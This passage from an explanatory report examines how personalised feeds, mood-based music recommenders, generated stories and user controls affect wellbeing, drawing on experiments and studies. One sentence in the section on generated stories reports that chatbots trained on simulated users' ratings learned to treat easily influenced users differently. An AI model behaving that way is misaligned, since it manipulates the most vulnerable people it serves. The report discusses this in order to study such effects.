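People who believe the harm is serious can point to Allcott and colleagues' calculation that psychological distress among Americans aged 18 to 24 worsened by 0.37 SD between 2008 and 2022, as social media spread. Leaving Instagram also helped women aged 18 to 24 more than twice as much as any other group, as Instagram's critics would have predicted. These women improved by 0.111 SD.

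Such experiments may well understate the harm. Participants left for a few weeks while their friends stayed, so they may have missed out on plans and conversations. If a whole school left together, its pupils might organise their social lives differently and gain more. The spread of Facebook through colleges in 2004 and 2005 is closer to a test of this because it affected whole student bodies. Its estimated effect was about 40% larger than that of leaving Facebook in 2020. People who left Instagram also moved straight to similar apps, so if those apps are harmful too, the experiment would detect little of the harm.

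The harm may also be concentrated in a minority of users, since an average improvement of 0.111 SD could mean that one young woman in five improved by 0.55 SD and the rest not at all. Amnesty interviewed the parents of two French girls who died by suicide at 15, and young people who had struggled with depression or self-harm. One of these young people, Maëlle, joined TikTok for funny videos while she was being bullied at school. She then became absorbed in a song about the singer's dark moments, and her feed filled with depressive content. Interviews can't establish what caused an illness or a death, but this sequence closely matches what happened on the test accounts.

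Sceptics point out that the measured effects are small. The largest experiment found benefits of 0.04 to 0.06 SD, far smaller than the effect of an ordinary psychological treatment. The result for young women came from an unplanned analysis, and the difference between the age and gender groups on Instagram was not quite statistically significant. People who were unhappier at the start also did not benefit significantly more from leaving than others did, although we might expect them to if social media hurt vulnerable people most.

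They also distrust the correlations behind much of the alarm, since unhappiness may itself lead teenagers to spend more time online. Allcott and colleagues tested the accuracy of such methods on their own participants. Comparing heavy and light users, or following the same people over time, gave estimates that were biased in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign. Studies using these methods could therefore understate harm as well as exaggerate it.

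The cause of the decline since 2008 is also unclear, since many other things in young people's lives changed over the same years. Allcott and colleagues note that leaving Instagram had an effect on 18- to 24-year-olds about 17% as large as the decline, but warn that this can't show how much of the decline Instagram caused. Some teenagers may also depend on social media for support they don't get at home. Among the test accounts that lingered on mental-health videos, those that had searched for help received more supportive videos than harmful ones. The Douyin experiment also suggests that taking an app away can make people feel worse.

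Haidt's argument is about adolescents, but the deactivation experiment recruited only adults. The closest group in the experiment to 14-year-old girls was women aged 18 to 24. Younger girls may be harmed more because they are more sensitive to comparison with others, or less because their parents limit the damage. Most of Haidt's argument also concerns social media as a whole rather than personalised feeds. Even if he is right, turning off personalisation might leave much of the harm in place, because teenagers could still compare themselves with classmates and be bullied by them.

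Reverse causation and harm from the feed can occur together. A girl who already dislikes her body may linger on pictures of thin women, and the feed may then show her so many that she feels worse and lingers longer. Evidence that she was unhappy first would not rule out harm, because she might still have felt better with a feed that did not respond to her unhappiness. Researchers could test this by giving teenagers who already feel bad about their bodies either their usual feed or one that ignores how long they linger on such posts, and comparing how the two groups feel some months later.

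## What happens when music and stories are fitted to a person's mood?

If a viewer lingers on sad videos, a feed's ranking model can learn to fill the feed with them without estimating the viewer's mood. Music services often deal with mood more directly. They ask listeners how they feel or what the music is for, or try to infer this from behaviour, and then choose songs to suit.

### Estimating a mood

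Researchers commonly describe a mood with two numbers. Valence measures how pleasant it is, and arousal, which music services usually call energy, measures how active it is. A pleasant, energetic mood is roughly happiness, and a pleasant, calm one is roughly tenderness. An unpleasant mood is closer to anger if it is energetic and to sadness if it is not.

Spotify has given outside developers scores for each track's valence (how positive it sounds) and energy, along with measures such as tempo and loudness. Software can guess a person's mood by averaging the scores of the last few songs they chose. This works only if people choose music that matches how they feel, so it would be wrong about a tired driver who plays dance music to stay awake.

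Other behaviour can improve the guess. Someone who searches for "breakup songs" at midnight and then skips three cheerful tracks is more likely to be sad than someone who does only one of those things. *A Survey of Affective Recommender Systems* (2025) describes less obvious signals, including changes in how long a person browses, a sustained rise in the skin's electrical conductance and a long spell of rain. Like other implicit signals, a skip or a long browse is easy to misread.

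To train a model on such signals, engineers need examples where they already know the mood, and they usually get these by asking people how they feel. *MeloTune* (2026) describes an app that picks music without waiting for a request, and its designers plan to treat the mood a user reports as the correct answer. They concede that this mixes the model's errors with those of users who misjudge their own feelings. If the model predicts sadness and the listener reports feeling fine, it is hard to tell which is wrong.

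### What Spotify patented and what it offers

Spotify has patented a way to estimate mood from the voice. *Identification of taste attributes from an audio signal* (Hulaud, 2021) describes software that picks out the words and analyses the background noise in a recording of someone speaking, then selects media to match. The company applied for the patent in February 2018 and received it in January 2021.

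According to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify's latest invention monitors your speech, determines your emotional state*, software described in a Spotify patent could use intonation, stress and rhythm to classify a listener as happy, angry, afraid, sad or neutral. It could also estimate the listener's age, gender and accent, and use traffic, birdsong or other people's voices to infer where they were. The software would combine all this with the listener's history, ratings and friends' profiles, then play or display a recommendation. Spotify argued in the patent that people find it tedious to answer questions about their tastes.

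The digital rights group Access Now argued in an open letter, *Dear Spotify* (2021), that monitoring people's emotions would give Spotify dangerous power over them and that an always-on microphone would collect sensitive information. Spotify replied that it had never used the technology in any product and had no plans to. A coalition that included more than 180 musicians and human rights organisations then asked the company to promise publicly that it never would.

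Companies patent many ideas that they never build, so the patent is evidence of what interested Spotify, not of what its app does. Spotify's reply dates from 2021 and concerns only the technology in the patent, so it doesn't rule out that the company infers mood from skips or searches.

The mood features Spotify now advertises mostly rely on listeners to describe what they want. Spotify's *Prompted Playlist in Beta Coming to Premium Listeners in More Markets* announced a tool that turns a written request, such as warm acoustic songs for a slow Sunday morning, into a playlist. Spotify began testing it in New Zealand in December 2025 and extended it to the United States, Canada and several other countries in early 2026. The tool draws on the person's full Spotify listening history and current trends, and gives a short reason for each song.

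Spotify added more tools of this kind during 2026. Listeners can ask for music in conversation and refine the results with follow-up requests (Mangalam, *Spotify's new conversational AI can play tracks you request*, July 2026). An iPhone mode for runners builds a workout playlist from the type of music, length and tempo they choose (Kerns, *Spotify's getting a cool new feature for runners*, 2026). In September, Spotify began letting some subscribers describe what they want more or less of on their home page, including music for a particular part of the day (Hypebot, *Spotify Now Lets Listeners Tell Its Algorithm What They Want*, 2026). Deezer has a simpler version, Flow Moods, in which the listener picks one of six moods.

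A service that asks about mood can still make inferences from behaviour. Two people who request "music for a quiet evening" may get different playlists if one usually plays sad songs at night.

### Match it, lift it or follow the request

Once a service has an estimate of someone's mood, its designers have to decide what to do with it. They can match the mood with similar music, try to lift it, or follow what the listener asks for. A simple rule covers all three:

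Valence of next song = current mood + step × (target mood − current mood)

Suppose valence runs from −1 to 1, and a listener at −0.6 opens the app. A step of 0 matches her mood. A step of 1 goes straight to the target, which might be a fairly cheerful 0.4. A step of 0.25 gets there gradually. If each song brought her mood into line with its own valence, the service would choose these songs:

| | Song 1 | Song 2 | Song 3 | Song 4 |
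|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match | −0.60 | −0.60 | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| Lift at once | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Lift gradually | −0.35 | −0.16 | −0.02 | 0.08 |

A service that follows requests would let the listener set the target. She might choose 0.4, or −0.8 if she wants a good cry.

The gradual version depends on her mood moving with the music. If her mood stays at −0.6 while the songs get happier, the playlist may start to annoy her. The service also can't tell from her silence whether she is feeling better or has left the room.

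A recommender that optimises for engagement can end up matching a listener's mood or countering it without anyone at the company choosing either approach. If unhappy listeners skip cheerful songs, a model trained to avoid skips will learn to play them sad ones, and it will do the opposite if they skip sad songs. Either way, the company won't have learned which playlist left people feeling better.

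Zeng (2025), in *Enhancing Music Recommendation with User Mood Input*, tested a system that recommended music based on the mood a listener wanted. Participants received one recommendation from this system and one from a system that ignored mood, without knowing which was which. They rated the mood-based recommendations significantly higher. This is good evidence that asking about mood can help a service find songs people like at that moment, but Zeng did not measure whether anyone's mood improved.

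For *The BEATS Dataset* (2026), researchers sorted playlists by purpose, such as relaxing or improving mood, introspection, and motivation for work or study, by comparing each playlist's description with words related to wellbeing. They then recorded people's physical responses as they listened in daily life, and sent them short surveys about the music's effects. Researchers could use such data to check whether playlists described as relaxing actually relax listeners.

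### When sad music helps and when it doesn't

A streaming service would log the same play for two people who listen to the same sad song for different reasons. One may find it comforting because the singer seems to understand and the song feels like company. The other may use it to ruminate, which means going over the same distressing thoughts repeatedly.

Psychologists try to separate these uses with the Healthy-Unhealthy Music Scale, a 13-item questionnaire. Signs of unhealthy use include playing music to avoid other people, ruminating to it and feeling worse afterwards. In *Tag2Risk*, Surana, Goyal and colleagues (2020) gave the questionnaire to 541 users of Last.fm, which records what its users play. The participants also completed a standard questionnaire on anxiety and depression symptoms and let the researchers collect their listening histories from around the same time. The researchers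 classed 142 people as at risk of depression and 193 as not at risk, based on their symptoms.

The more distressed people were, the more they tended to use music in unhealthy ways, with a correlation of 0.55 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Some of this must come from overlap between the questionnaires, since both include questions about feeling bad. The distressed group scored about the same as the other group on healthy uses, so distressed people seemed no less likely to use music in helpful ways.

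The songs differed much less between at-risk listeners and the others. The researchers took the emotional words that Last.fm users had attached to each participant's favourite tracks and sorted them into nine categories. In the analysis with the clearest result, words for sadness made up roughly 1.2% of the emotional words for the typical at-risk listener and 0.9% for the typical listener not at risk. The at-risk group also played slightly more music that people had described as tender.

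In a second study of the same people, *Static and Dynamic Measures of Active Music Listening*, Surana, Goyal and Alluri (2020) used Spotify's scores for the sound of each track and examined how listening changed over six months. They divided each person's listening history into sessions separated by gaps of at least two hours. The average person had 292 sessions. They measured repetition in each session as the share of plays that were of songs heard more than once, so a session of five plays with one song played twice would score 0.4.

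| Listening pattern | Correlation with distress |
|---|---|
| Number of sessions | 0.16 |
| Total plays | 0.11 |
| Repetition within sessions | 0.16 |
| Persistence of sad music from one session to the next | 0.10 |

These relationships are weak. A correlation of 0.10 accounts for about 1% of the differences between people, so a service could not use it to diagnose anyone. The sound of the music, averaged over the six months, did not differ significantly between people at risk and those not at risk.

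The persistence of sad music is also the least certain finding in the table. The researchers tested 24 measures of how listening varied or persisted, and three correlated significantly with distress, where chance alone would produce about one. They checked each correlation against randomly shuffled scores, but the procedure they describe doesn't correct for the number of tests.

Even a reliable correlation would not show what causes what. Distress may lead people to repeat sad songs, repeating them may deepen the distress, or both may follow from something else, such as a breakup. Surana and colleagues leave open whether this kind of listening does good or harm in the long run. Their sample was 82% male and came largely from Last.fm groups on Reddit and Facebook. The study also didn't separate songs people chose from songs software recommended.

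The studies give a reason to be careful about matching music to mood automatically. Distress was much more closely related to how people used music than to what they played, but a recommender has much better information about what they played. If distressed people also play slightly more music, a company that rewards its system for plays has no commercial reason to find out whether matching helps them.

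No published experiment appears to have given people a mood-matching recommender for months and compared their wellbeing with that of people who had an ordinary one. It is therefore unknown whether long-term matching comforts unhappy listeners, prolongs their unhappiness or makes no difference. The long-term effects of recommendations meant to lift people's mood are also unknown.

### The Facebook emotion experiment

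In January 2012, Facebook tested whether changing the emotional content of a feed affects people, though for only a week. It showed some users fewer positive posts from their friends and others fewer negative ones. The study covered about 689,000 people, and software counted the positive and negative words in their own subsequent posts. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the results in 2014 as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*.

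People who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones, and people who saw fewer negative posts did the reverse. The effects were tiny. Cutting positive posts reduced positive words by about one per thousand words written, and the largest effect in the study was 0.02 standard deviations, which only an enormous sample could have detected.

The researchers measured what people wrote, which may differ from how they felt. For example, someone whose friends all seem miserable may decide out of tact not to post a cheerful holiday photo. The experiment also assigned the changes at random, whereas a mood-matching feed would give the saddest posts to people who were already sad. Sad people might respond more strongly than the average user, or they might be relieved that others felt the same.

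Other researchers have looked for emotional contagion without altering anyone's feed. *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, 2014) found that rain changed the emotional content of Facebook users' status messages, and also affected messages by their friends in cities where it wasn't raining. Since rain in one city is unlikely to affect people in another directly, this suggests that the emotion spread through the messages. *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media* (Ferrara and Yang, 2015) compared the tweets people had been exposed to with what they posted. This is weaker evidence, because people may follow accounts that share their outlook, and the method accounts for only some of the alternative explanations.

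The Facebook study caused a public outcry because users did not know they were taking part. The company treated their acceptance of its data policy as consent. Cornell University, where one of the researchers worked, decided that its ethics board did not need to review the project because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. *The ethics and editorial challenges of internet-based research*, written by journal editors, notes that internet studies were already raising questions about ethics approval, informed consent and how much participants knew.

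Facebook's experiment tested whether a feed could alter people's emotions, which is different from testing the colour of a button. Ferrara and Yang object that such experiments manipulate content on a massive scale, with unknown consequences for the individuals involved. Facebook's defenders could reply that the company changes its ranking all the time and doesn't publish most of these changes. If publishing a study brings more criticism than keeping it private, companies may stop publishing.

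The small effect does not settle the question of consent. A music service that steered unhappy listeners towards cheerful songs without telling them would face the same objection, even if the songs cheered them up. By Ashton and Franklin's standard, it would matter whether those listeners wanted the service to change their mood, and some may prefer to stay sad for an evening.

### When the system makes the song or story

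All these systems choose from existing works. Generative software can instead make something for one person. For example, a language model can write a story in which the user plays a character, and a music model can produce a song from a typed description.

Spotify has begun to do this with speech through Studio, a desktop app that makes "Personal Podcasts" from a user's listening history, material on the web and, with permission, their calendar and inbox. It can prepare someone for the day ahead or turn their travel bookings and saved places into an audio guide. Only some adult subscribers in some countries can use the app. They can ask what it has stored about them and delete that information.

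Spotify also plans to let listeners change existing songs. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify plans Q1 2027 launch for AI covers and remixes tool* (2026) reports that the company is considering charging $4 to $5 a month and may unveil the tool around the Grammy Awards in February. Artists who use the distributors Believe and TuneCore can choose whether to take part, and those who do will earn royalties from the covers and remixes, according to Hypebot's *Believe, TuneCore Artists Can Opt Into Spotify’s AI Remix Tool* (2026).

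A system that makes or alters a work to suit the person who will watch or hear it is a bigger change than one that recommends AI-generated work made by others. Meta and OpenAI both launched feeds of AI-generated short videos in September 2025, and these mostly showed people clips that other users had made. An ordinary recommender can rank such clips just as it ranks filmed ones.

A listener might want a slow, hopeful song about moving to a new city. A catalogue may contain slow songs about moving and hopeful songs about cities, but no song that fits the whole request. A music generator can write one, then change the tempo or the second verse if she doesn't like it. It could also lift her mood within a single track, starting at a valence of −0.6 and ending near 0, whereas a playlist has to jump from one finished song to the next.

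Generating a work for one person also changes what the system can learn from. Collaborative filtering works because many people respond to the same song, but nobody else has heard a song made for one listener. The system has to rely on her reactions and on other people's responses to similar works. It may get her reactions much faster, though. A film viewer can do little except keep watching or stop, while someone in a role-play story reveals what they want with every line they type, and the next scene can change in response.

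Generating stories for each reader strengthens the incentives described in earlier sections. A recommender can only choose the most absorbing story in its catalogue, while a generator could try many versions and keep the one that holds a particular reader's attention longest. Chatbots trained on simulated users' ratings have already learned to treat easily influenced users differently from everyone else. A generated story also never has to end, so it lacks the stopping point that a series has at its last episode. A company could instead train a generator to bring stories to a satisfying close, or let users set a length in advance.

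Outsiders would find it harder to check what people receive if a model generated it for each person. Researchers can set up test accounts on TikTok and label the videos it recommends, because those videos exist independently of the account. But a conversation that a model wrote for one teenager exists only in that teenager's history, and a test account would get a different one.

### What is known about the effects

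The best recent figures on young people are about AI companions, which are chatbots that people use for company. They are the closest thing to role-play stories, though people can use either without the other. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. Gallup ran the survey with the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, and Pinterest also appears in the title of Gallup's page on the study.

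People who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but the researchers warn that they can't tell whether loneliness leads young people to AI, AI affects their social lives, or something else explains both. Respondents with online-only friends were also more likely to use AI for companionship. About 93% of respondents had at least one strong friendship in person, which doesn't fit the idea that young people have replaced their friends with chatbots.

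Young people's opinions of their AI companions varied a lot between countries. Almost half of the Australians who had one rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% in Poland. Medium was the most common rating in most countries. People may expect much less from a chatbot than from a friend, so the ratings can't be compared directly with those for human friendships.

Young people also use ordinary feeds to manage their feelings. In the survey, six in ten said they often or always scrolled through online content when they were lonely. Those who scrolled found it about as helpful as others found spending time with a friend in person. This doesn't show that an hour of scrolling would help a lonely person as much as an hour with a friend, because the answers rely on people's memories of how they felt soon afterwards, and people choose the coping method they think suits them.

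The nearest experiment that tests cause is about general AI assistants. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to avoid AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, spent more time socialising and saw more people in person. They were still less lonely two weeks after they started using AI again.

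The result for loneliness is fairly fragile. Its p-value is 0.03, so a difference at least this large would occur about 3% of the time if giving up AI had no effect. Participants knew which group they were in, and some may have made an effort to see people during their break. The study is more informative about how an effect could arise. Some participants said they had asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI, which brought them into contact with someone.

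That explanation doesn't fully apply to entertainment. Most participants (84.4%) used AI mainly for productivity, and people don't usually ask a neighbour to make up a story for them. The effect of a generated song or story probably depends on what it replaces. An hour with a role-play character might replace time with friends or another hour on TikTok.

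## Can users steer the feed or switch it off?

People who dislike what a feed shows them can often press a "not interested" button, edit a list of their interests, switch to an unpersonalised version or set a time limit. Some of these controls change the feed a good deal. But many people don't know about them, and researchers have seldom checked whether those who use them are better off.

### "Not interested"

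TikTok's "not interested" button is easy to miss because users have to hold a finger on the video or open the share menu to find it. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the button works. The researchers' software gave each new account an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting by searching for the topic and watching 25 of the results. It then scrolled through 200 recommended videos, watching the ones on the topic and skipping the rest. The account's topic made up 44.5% of those recommendations for cooking and for betting, and 38% for fitness. On an account that skipped every video, cooking made up 8.5% and the other two topics 1.5% each.

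The researchers then copied these accounts by sending TikTok the same viewing history from new ones, so they could compare different responses. In a first test with cooking, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped everything within two seconds, and 4.75% for accounts that pressed "not interested". This last share was no higher than on an account without a history.

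The main experiment repeated the comparison five times for each topic. In a final stage, some accounts stopped rejecting videos on the topic and began watching them again. The researchers counted a relapse if such an account then got significantly more videos on the topic than a matching account that kept rejecting them.

| | Cooking | Fitness | Sports betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button worked better than skipping | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
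| Relapse after skipping | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Relapse after using the button | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Ars Technica's *TikTok users don't have as much agency over their FYPs* (2026), a news report on the study, says negative feedback works only temporarily unless users keep repeating it. The experiment doesn't establish that, because the accounts that relapsed had started watching the topic again, and no account stopped pressing the button while continuing to skip the videos. A feed probably should respond when someone returns to cooking videos. The same response is more worrying with betting, where a person who is trying to quit may watch one video in a weak moment and then get more.

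These accounts had no other interests to replace the one they rejected, and they never liked a video or followed anyone. Kaplan and colleagues therefore don't claim that real users would get the same results. In Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your 'Not Interested' requests?* (2026), Kaplan still advises people to use the "Not Interested" button, because it generally works better than swiping past a video.

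Real users had less success on YouTube. In *Does This Button Work?*, Ricks and McCrosky (2022) studied 22,722 volunteers for Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. The volunteers installed an extension that put a "Stop Recommending" button on every suggested video. Clicking it secretly pressed one of YouTube's own buttons, chosen at random for each volunteer, and the researchers counted how often YouTube recommended similar videos afterwards.

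Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, tested the same buttons with automated accounts in August 2022. Each account watched 40 videos on one topic, such as atheism or right-wing politics, and then tried up to 40 times to remove that topic from its recommendations.

| YouTube control | Similar videos prevented for volunteers | Fall in topic on home page for automated accounts |
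|---|---|---|
| "Not interested" | 11% | 88% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% | 49% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |

The two studies measured different things, but repetition probably explains much of the gap for "not interested". The automated accounts rejected one topic repeatedly and watched nothing in the meantime, whereas the volunteers chose what to reject and kept using YouTube, perhaps watching similar videos. Mozilla's figures are therefore a better guide to what an ordinary user can expect. Even the automated accounts had no significant effect on the recommendations beside a video.

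In a survey of American adults by Liu and colleagues, 44% didn't know that YouTube's "not interested" button existed. Among those who knew about it and had received unwanted recommendations, 83% had used it, and users rated its effectiveness at 3.4 out of 5 on average. Mozilla's volunteers were more negative, and one said of unwanted videos, "Eventually it always comes back." They had joined a project about regrettable recommendations, so they may already have been unusually dissatisfied. Neither study measured whether people enjoyed YouTube more after using the feedback buttons.

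### Editing a list of interests

When someone rejects a video, the service has to guess whether they dislike the topic, the person who made it or just that video. Instagram now has a feature called Your Algorithm, which shows people some of the interests Instagram has inferred about them and lets them correct those interests in ordinary words. Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, describe how Meta built it.

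On Instagram, a language model reads a condensed record of someone's recent activity and proposes interests, such as "painting" or "reality TV". The system then searches the person's history for activity that supports each interest and drops any with fewer than three examples. It displays a selection of the rest, and the user can promote them, remove them or type in new ones. Instagram stores these edits separately from its own guesses and gives them priority until the user changes them. If someone removes reality TV and later watches a clip from a dating show, reality TV should stay off the list.

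In one review, 393 users rated about 88.5% of the displayed interests as accurate. The most common reason for rejecting an interest (41%) was that they had watched such content without being interested in it. Another 29% of rejections concerned passing interests. Such mistakes would be hard for a recommender to detect from viewing alone.

A person who adds painting as an interest may never have watched a video about it, so the system can't rely on their history. It searches for matching videos, raises their scores and can reserve places for them near the top of the feed. It also tracks how many it has shown, so that painting doesn't fill the feed. On average, 79.6% of the interests a user added produced at least one matching video later that day. One video is a low standard, and when the researchers disabled these features for a random group of users, a similar measure fell by 33.5 percentage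 points, so many people still got a match without them.

To suppress an interest, Instagram groups similar videos and filters out the groups that match, but related videos can still get through. Guo and colleagues tested an extra step that lowers the scores of ordinary recommendations resembling the suppressed interest. They randomly assigned users to the filter alone or to the filter with this step. The extra step reduced the share of suppressed interests that reappeared in users' recommendations by 11.8% on the same day, 21.8% at seven days, 15.3% at 14 days and 24.0% at 28 days.

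These reductions are relative to the existing filter, not to having no control, and the paper doesn't say how often suppressed interests reappeared with that filter. If 50 of every 100 did, about 44 would reappear on the same day with the new step, and about 38 at 28 days. That would be a real improvement, but many people would still see things they had asked not to see.

Guo and colleagues found that users who had added at least one interest liked 11.55% of the videos that matched an interest they had added and 9.90% of other recommendations. But they skipped the matching videos slightly more often and spent 10% less time on each. People may approve of what they asked for but find it less absorbing, which would fit the gap between stated and revealed preferences. The two sets of videos differed in other ways too, so the comparison can't show that editing caused the difference. Guo and colleagues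 don't report how many people edit their interests, or whether those who do are more satisfied.

### Switching personalisation off

Large services in the European Union have to offer a version of the feed that doesn't rely on profiling, but these versions differ. With personalisation off, TikTok's main feed shows videos popular locally and worldwide, according to Digital Watch's *TikTok adapts to EU regulations*. On Facebook and Instagram, people can choose to see Reels and Stories only from accounts they follow, newest first, as the technology site 9to5Mac reported when Meta announced the option.

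A person who wants to avoid diet videos could therefore get different results on TikTok and Instagram. On TikTok, they would still see any diet videos that were generally popular. On Instagram, they would see none from strangers but plenty from dieting accounts they already follow. Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X suggests that an earlier ranking can also keep influencing what people see through the accounts it led them to follow.

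Companies have published little about how many people use these options. In the experiment on X, which offers algorithmic and chronological feeds side by side, about a quarter of participants were already using the chronological one. Fewer people probably use such a feed where the choice is harder to find or doesn't last. *How to turn off recommendation algorithms on the main social media platforms*, a guide from the Finnish innovation fund Sitra, gives LinkedIn five out of five for usability because people can switch for a single visit or permanently. TikTok's switch is in its settings menu, under content preferences. In April 2025, the German civil rights group Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025) and others complained to Ireland's regulator about how Meta offers its feeds that don't use profiling.

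The clearest benefit of switching off personalisation so far is that people use the app less, as on Douyin. It has not been shown to improve mental health, and some people enjoy the feed less. Someone who mainly wants to scroll less may accept that, but someone who only wants fewer videos about one topic would give up a lot to avoid them.

### Time limits and reminders

Time limits are meant to help people stop using a feed, without changing how it is ranked. They worked fairly well in Allcott and colleagues' experiment, but the participants had volunteered for a study and usually couldn't override a limit until the next day.

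Companies' own tools have attracted far fewer users. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) compared what Meta and TikTok told European regulators with internal documents released in American lawsuits. Take-up of tools such as screen-time settings and break reminders was often below 2% among under-18s. Meta had correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not turn on an optional reminder to take a break.

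TikTok also limited how much its tools could reduce use. According to the documents, its leaders would accept a drop of up to 5% in the time that minors and very heavy users spent on the app. Chapman and Steinberg calculate that a 5% cut would save about 12 minutes a day for the heaviest tenth of users aged 13 to 17, who spent more than four hours a day on TikTok. In TikTok's tests, the tools reduced minors' use by about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 at weekends, according to an expert for the plaintiffs.

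Most of the released documents support the plaintiffs' arguments, some are several years old, and the companies say they have not yet had a full chance to present other evidence. Still, the documents suggest that the companies were not surprised that few people used their tools, and that TikTok judged its tools partly by how little they reduced use of the app.

### The sleep reminders that kept people up

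A reminder can increase the behaviour it is meant to reduce. Luo and colleagues studied a campaign on a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded friendly clips, mostly under thirty seconds long, telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep.

The campaign ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022. The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to receive the reminders, and everyone else had the usual ranking. When a user in the reminder group used the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the ranking software raised the reminders' scores until one appeared in that person's feed. The campaign therefore changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos that an average user gets in a day. The researchers analysed 100,000 people from each group.

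Only 18.5% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group, because many people never opened the app that late and the bonus didn't guarantee that a reminder would appear in the feed. Yet during the campaign the treatment group as a whole spent 14.75% more time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. than the control group, and 2.18% more time overall. If the campaign affected only people who received a reminder, it raised their late-night use by about 93%, a surprisingly large effect for one short clip. Among people who never used the app at night, the two groups behaved alike, which suggests that the random assignment worked.

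The effect outlasted the campaign. Total use remained 0.8% to 1.0% higher for six weeks before the difference faded, but late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

Luo and colleagues argue that the campaign gave the algorithm evidence of an interest it had missed. Suppose the recommender underestimates how much someone likes celebrity videos. It seldom shows them any, so it collects little evidence that could correct the mistake. The reminder then puts a celebrity in their feed, and they watch. The recommender registers the view as a sign of interest but doesn't register the clip's message, "go to sleep". It shows them more celebrity videos, and they stay on the app longer.

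The novelty of seeing a famous actor tell people to go to bed may explain part of the initial jump in late-night use, since the increase at least halved once the campaign ended, but it can't easily explain the rest. If novelty were the only cause, the extra viewing should have centred on the reminders and faded soon after them. Instead it continued for weeks, and the mix of recommended videos changed. Games, anime and sport made up more of the recommendations, while books, cars and farming made up less. In general, the categories that gained most were those that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the campaign.

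The researchers also considered whether the clips had worked as advertisements for celebrity content. People became more likely to watch what the app recommended, but the increase was no greater for categories related to celebrities. They also didn't watch more live streams, as they might have if the clips had made them like the platform more. Luo and colleagues think the recommender got better at choosing videos within each category, though they can't rule out advertising effects entirely.

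Other results fit the hidden-interest explanation less well. In the eight weeks after the campaign, celebrity videos rose only from 2.03% to about 2.04% of recommendations, while games rose from 3.92% to 4.07%. Luo and colleagues also expected the biggest change among people who had received a moderate number of celebrity videos before the campaign, because the system would have had the most left to learn about them. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between the groups are not statistically significant.

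The recommender might instead have learned from the extra late-night viewing. If the clips kept people up for any reason, the system would have collected more data on what they watch at 3 a.m., which may well be games and anime. This would also change the feed lastingly, even if viewers had no hidden interest in celebrities. To test this, the platform could show everyone the reminders but keep some people's responses to them out of the training data. If the researchers are right, the lasting effect should shrink for those people.

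The experiment doesn't show that sleep reminders backfire in general. Nobody received a plain written reminder, or a clip of the same celebrities talking about something else, so we can't separate the effect of the advice from the effect of the celebrities who gave it. The researchers measured use, but not sleep, mood or satisfaction. If their explanation is right, people got a feed that suited them better and may have enjoyed it more, even as it kept them awake.

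### Who should do the work?

Critics object that controls leave users to fix problems they didn't create. Users have to find the button, press it repeatedly and notice when the unwanted videos return. One of Mozilla's volunteers complained of having to "routinely" prune recommendations. The people with the most to gain, such as a tired teenager at midnight or someone trying to give up gambling, may also find this hardest. Chapman and Steinberg consider relying on users to do this a particularly poor strategy for children, and quote a TikTok document that says minors have "minimal ability to self-regulate effectively".

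The best argument for user controls is that people want different things, and a company can't always tell what they want from their behaviour. Fitness videos may distress a person with an eating disorder and help someone else train for a race. Removing them from everyone's feed would hurt the runner, while leaving the decision to the ranking model would mean relying on signals that are often a poor guide to what a user wants. A single time limit wouldn't suit everyone either, since the amount of unwanted use varied widely among Allcott and colleagues' participants.

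Some people also make good use of controls that are easy to find. During Slokom and Bellogin's 53-day trial of film recommendations, the 22 participants changed their settings 248 times and asked the system not to recommend a title again at least 79 times. Their average satisfaction was 3.93 out of 5. The researchers conclude that variety works best as an option users can choose. But the participants had agreed to test a system built around control, and none of them tried a version without the controls.

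The objection is strongest when a control takes constant effort, but services can reduce that effort without making the same choice for everyone. A person who rejects betting videos and then watches one at 2 a.m. has given the feed two conflicting signals. If the service gave priority to the rejection until the person changed it, as Instagram is designed to do with edited interests, they wouldn't have to reject the videos again after every lapse.

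## Can ranking be designed to serve users better?

A company can make a personalised feed less dependent on engagement by keeping a weighted sum like X's and changing what goes into it. This is likely to cost the company less than switching to a chronological feed, which cut the time people spent on Facebook by 20% and on Instagram by 10% in the 2020 experiment.

Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, reviewed what companies had learned from using signals other than engagement to rank content. They combined public evidence, including leaked Facebook documents, with what staff from seven platforms said at a one-day workshop. Outsiders can't check many of the workshop claims, because the review doesn't name the platforms behind them.

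### Predicting survey answers

Survey-based ranking adds a predicted answer to the score:

Score = engagement score + weight × P(viewer would say the video was worth their time)

The company asks a small random sample of viewers the question, then trains a model on their answers to predict what everyone else would say about every video. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used such surveys.

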